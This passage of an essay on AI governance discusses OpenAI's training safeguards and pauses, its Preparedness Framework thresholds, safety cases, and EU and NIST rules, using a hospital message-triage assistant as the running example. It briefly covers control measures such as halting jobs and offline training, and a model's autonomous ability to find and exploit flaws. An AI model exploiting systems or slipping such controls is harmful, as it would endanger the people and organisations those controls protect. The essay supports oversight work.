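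This condition concerns protection, and OpenAI could meet it without explaining the agents' behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, safeguards now in place include training its most advanced models without live internet access and a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model without internet access can't reach outside websites, whatever the cause of its misbehaviour or mistake. The server check in Srivastava's refund-agent example works the same way.

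Axios reported in August that OpenAI had announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. The halt was one of two pauses by the company within three months. A pause with a fixed length is easy to verify, but it can end before anybody has learned anything. Pausing until safeguards are ready ties the length to the danger, but outsiders can't easily check whether the safeguards are ready.

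Halting training is different from halting a deployment. If OpenAI stops training its next model, the models it has already released keep running, and a hospital that rents one would notice no change. But when OpenAI rolled back the GPT-4o update, it changed a product people were using. A hospital that switches off its assistant doesn't affect the developer's training.

Pausing training and switching off a deployed assistant also differ in who bears the loss. A training pause mainly delays the developer and its investors, because nobody outside the company depends on a half-trained model. Switching off an assistant that a hospital uses can delay patients' care. A developer can therefore justify pausing training on weaker evidence than a hospital would need to withdraw a tool that outperforms its nurses. Training can still be dangerous, since a model that acts on the internet while it learns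 can do harm before release.

Withholding a model comes between these two. OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's standards. Users missed an improvement but lost nothing they already had. A company can make such a decision from test results alone, then keep looking for the cause without exposing the public to the model.

OpenAI also has rules that apply even when nothing has failed. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a model with "Critical" capability, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many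 well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

These rules address extreme dangers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers catastrophic and "systemic" risks from models the company has released, and some risks from models it uses internally. A misfiled message about chest pain is very unlikely to trigger either framework, so the hospital needs its own rule.

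### Safety cases and who decides

OpenAI has also begun to use *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) explains that a safety case assesses one system, whereas a company's general safety framework sets policy for the whole organisation. Developers can use a safety case to decide whether to deploy the system, and regulators can use it to check whether the developer has met its obligations.

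For the hospital's assistant, the main claim might be that at most 3 per cent of the messages in the routine pile are urgent. It would need at least three supporting claims: that the test messages resemble those patients send now, that the nurses who checked them recognise urgent messages reliably, and that the vendor has not changed the model since the test. Writing the claims out makes the weak ones easier to find. For example, a hospital that rents its model may find it has no evidence for the third claim.

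If a nurse finds five misses in 100 messages, the main claim loses its support, whatever the cause. People who want to continue must then offer a new argument. They could diagnose the fault, repair it and test again, or they could have a nurse read every routine message on the same day, so that a miss would do little harm. The second option doesn't require a diagnosis, but it loses most of the time the assistant was supposed to save.

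An unexplained failure weakens a safety case more if the case relies on the developer's understanding of the model. If the developer has argued that it knows all the ways its model can fail, a single failure of a kind it did not list is enough to refute the argument.

OpenAI accepts that its safety cases do not yet meet the standard used in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and attributes the difficulty of matching that standard to complexity that emerges at each new level of capability. For now, OpenAI believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Its early guidelines include investigating incidents in which a model misbehaves.

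OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, senior management approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions. All three groups belong to the company, which loses money and time if they decide to stop. The committee that monitored the torcetrapib trial was independent of Pfizer, although Pfizer, like OpenAI, had final authority.

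### Precise deadlines and vague thresholds

None of these rules requires anyone to find the technical cause before acting. They differ in what triggers them and in who first judges whether the trigger has occurred.

| Rule | Trigger | Response | Who judges first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 20 | Reason to suspect a breach of the Act | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall | Provider |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Reason to think that correct use may be dangerous | Suspend use | Deployer |
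| AI Act, Article 73 | Likely link between the system and serious harm | Report within 2, 10 or 15 days | Provider |
| Product Liability Directive | Likely defect or link that is too hard to prove | Pay compensation, unless the producer rebuts the presumption | Court |
| NIST, Manage 2.4 | Results inconsistent with intended use | Replace, disengage or deactivate | The organisation itself |
| *Preparedness Framework* | High or Critical capability | Withhold the model until safeguards suffice | OpenAI |

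The AI Act gives providers a 15-day deadline but sets no precise threshold for severity, such as how many missed emergencies are "reasonable and acceptable".

There are good reasons not to set a maximum error rate in law. The AI Act covers hiring, policing and medicine, and an error rate that is excellent in one field would be unacceptable in another. The right limit also depends on the alternative to the AI system, which differs between hospitals and can change during a single flu season. And a system can meet a legal limit without being useful. An assistant that marks every message as urgent would meet any limit on missed urgent messages, but nurses would still have to read the whole inbox.

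The objection to a vague rule is that it may not restrain the people it is meant for. If OpenAI had resumed training after a day and said it was confident in its safeguards, nobody outside the company could have shown that it had broken its commitment. The phrases "sufficiently minimized" and "as appropriate" have the same weakness. People who want to continue can interpret such wording to allow it, especially if they have just spent a lot of money on the system.

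The objection is strongest where a company interprets its own rule. Words such as "reasonable" bind a defendant in court because the court decides what they mean. Under the AI Act, a market surveillance authority can also interpret such words, once the relevant duties apply. Nobody outside OpenAI can judge whether it keeps its promises unless the company gives outsiders enough access to check.

A hospital can define for itself much of what the law leaves vague. It could write into its policy and its contract with the vendor that a failed test on a random sample of routine messages counts as "reason to consider" the assistant dangerous. The law would still leave room for judgement, but the hospital would have made that judgement before the failure. If its managers then ignored their own rule, they would find it very hard to persuade an authority that they had no reason to act.
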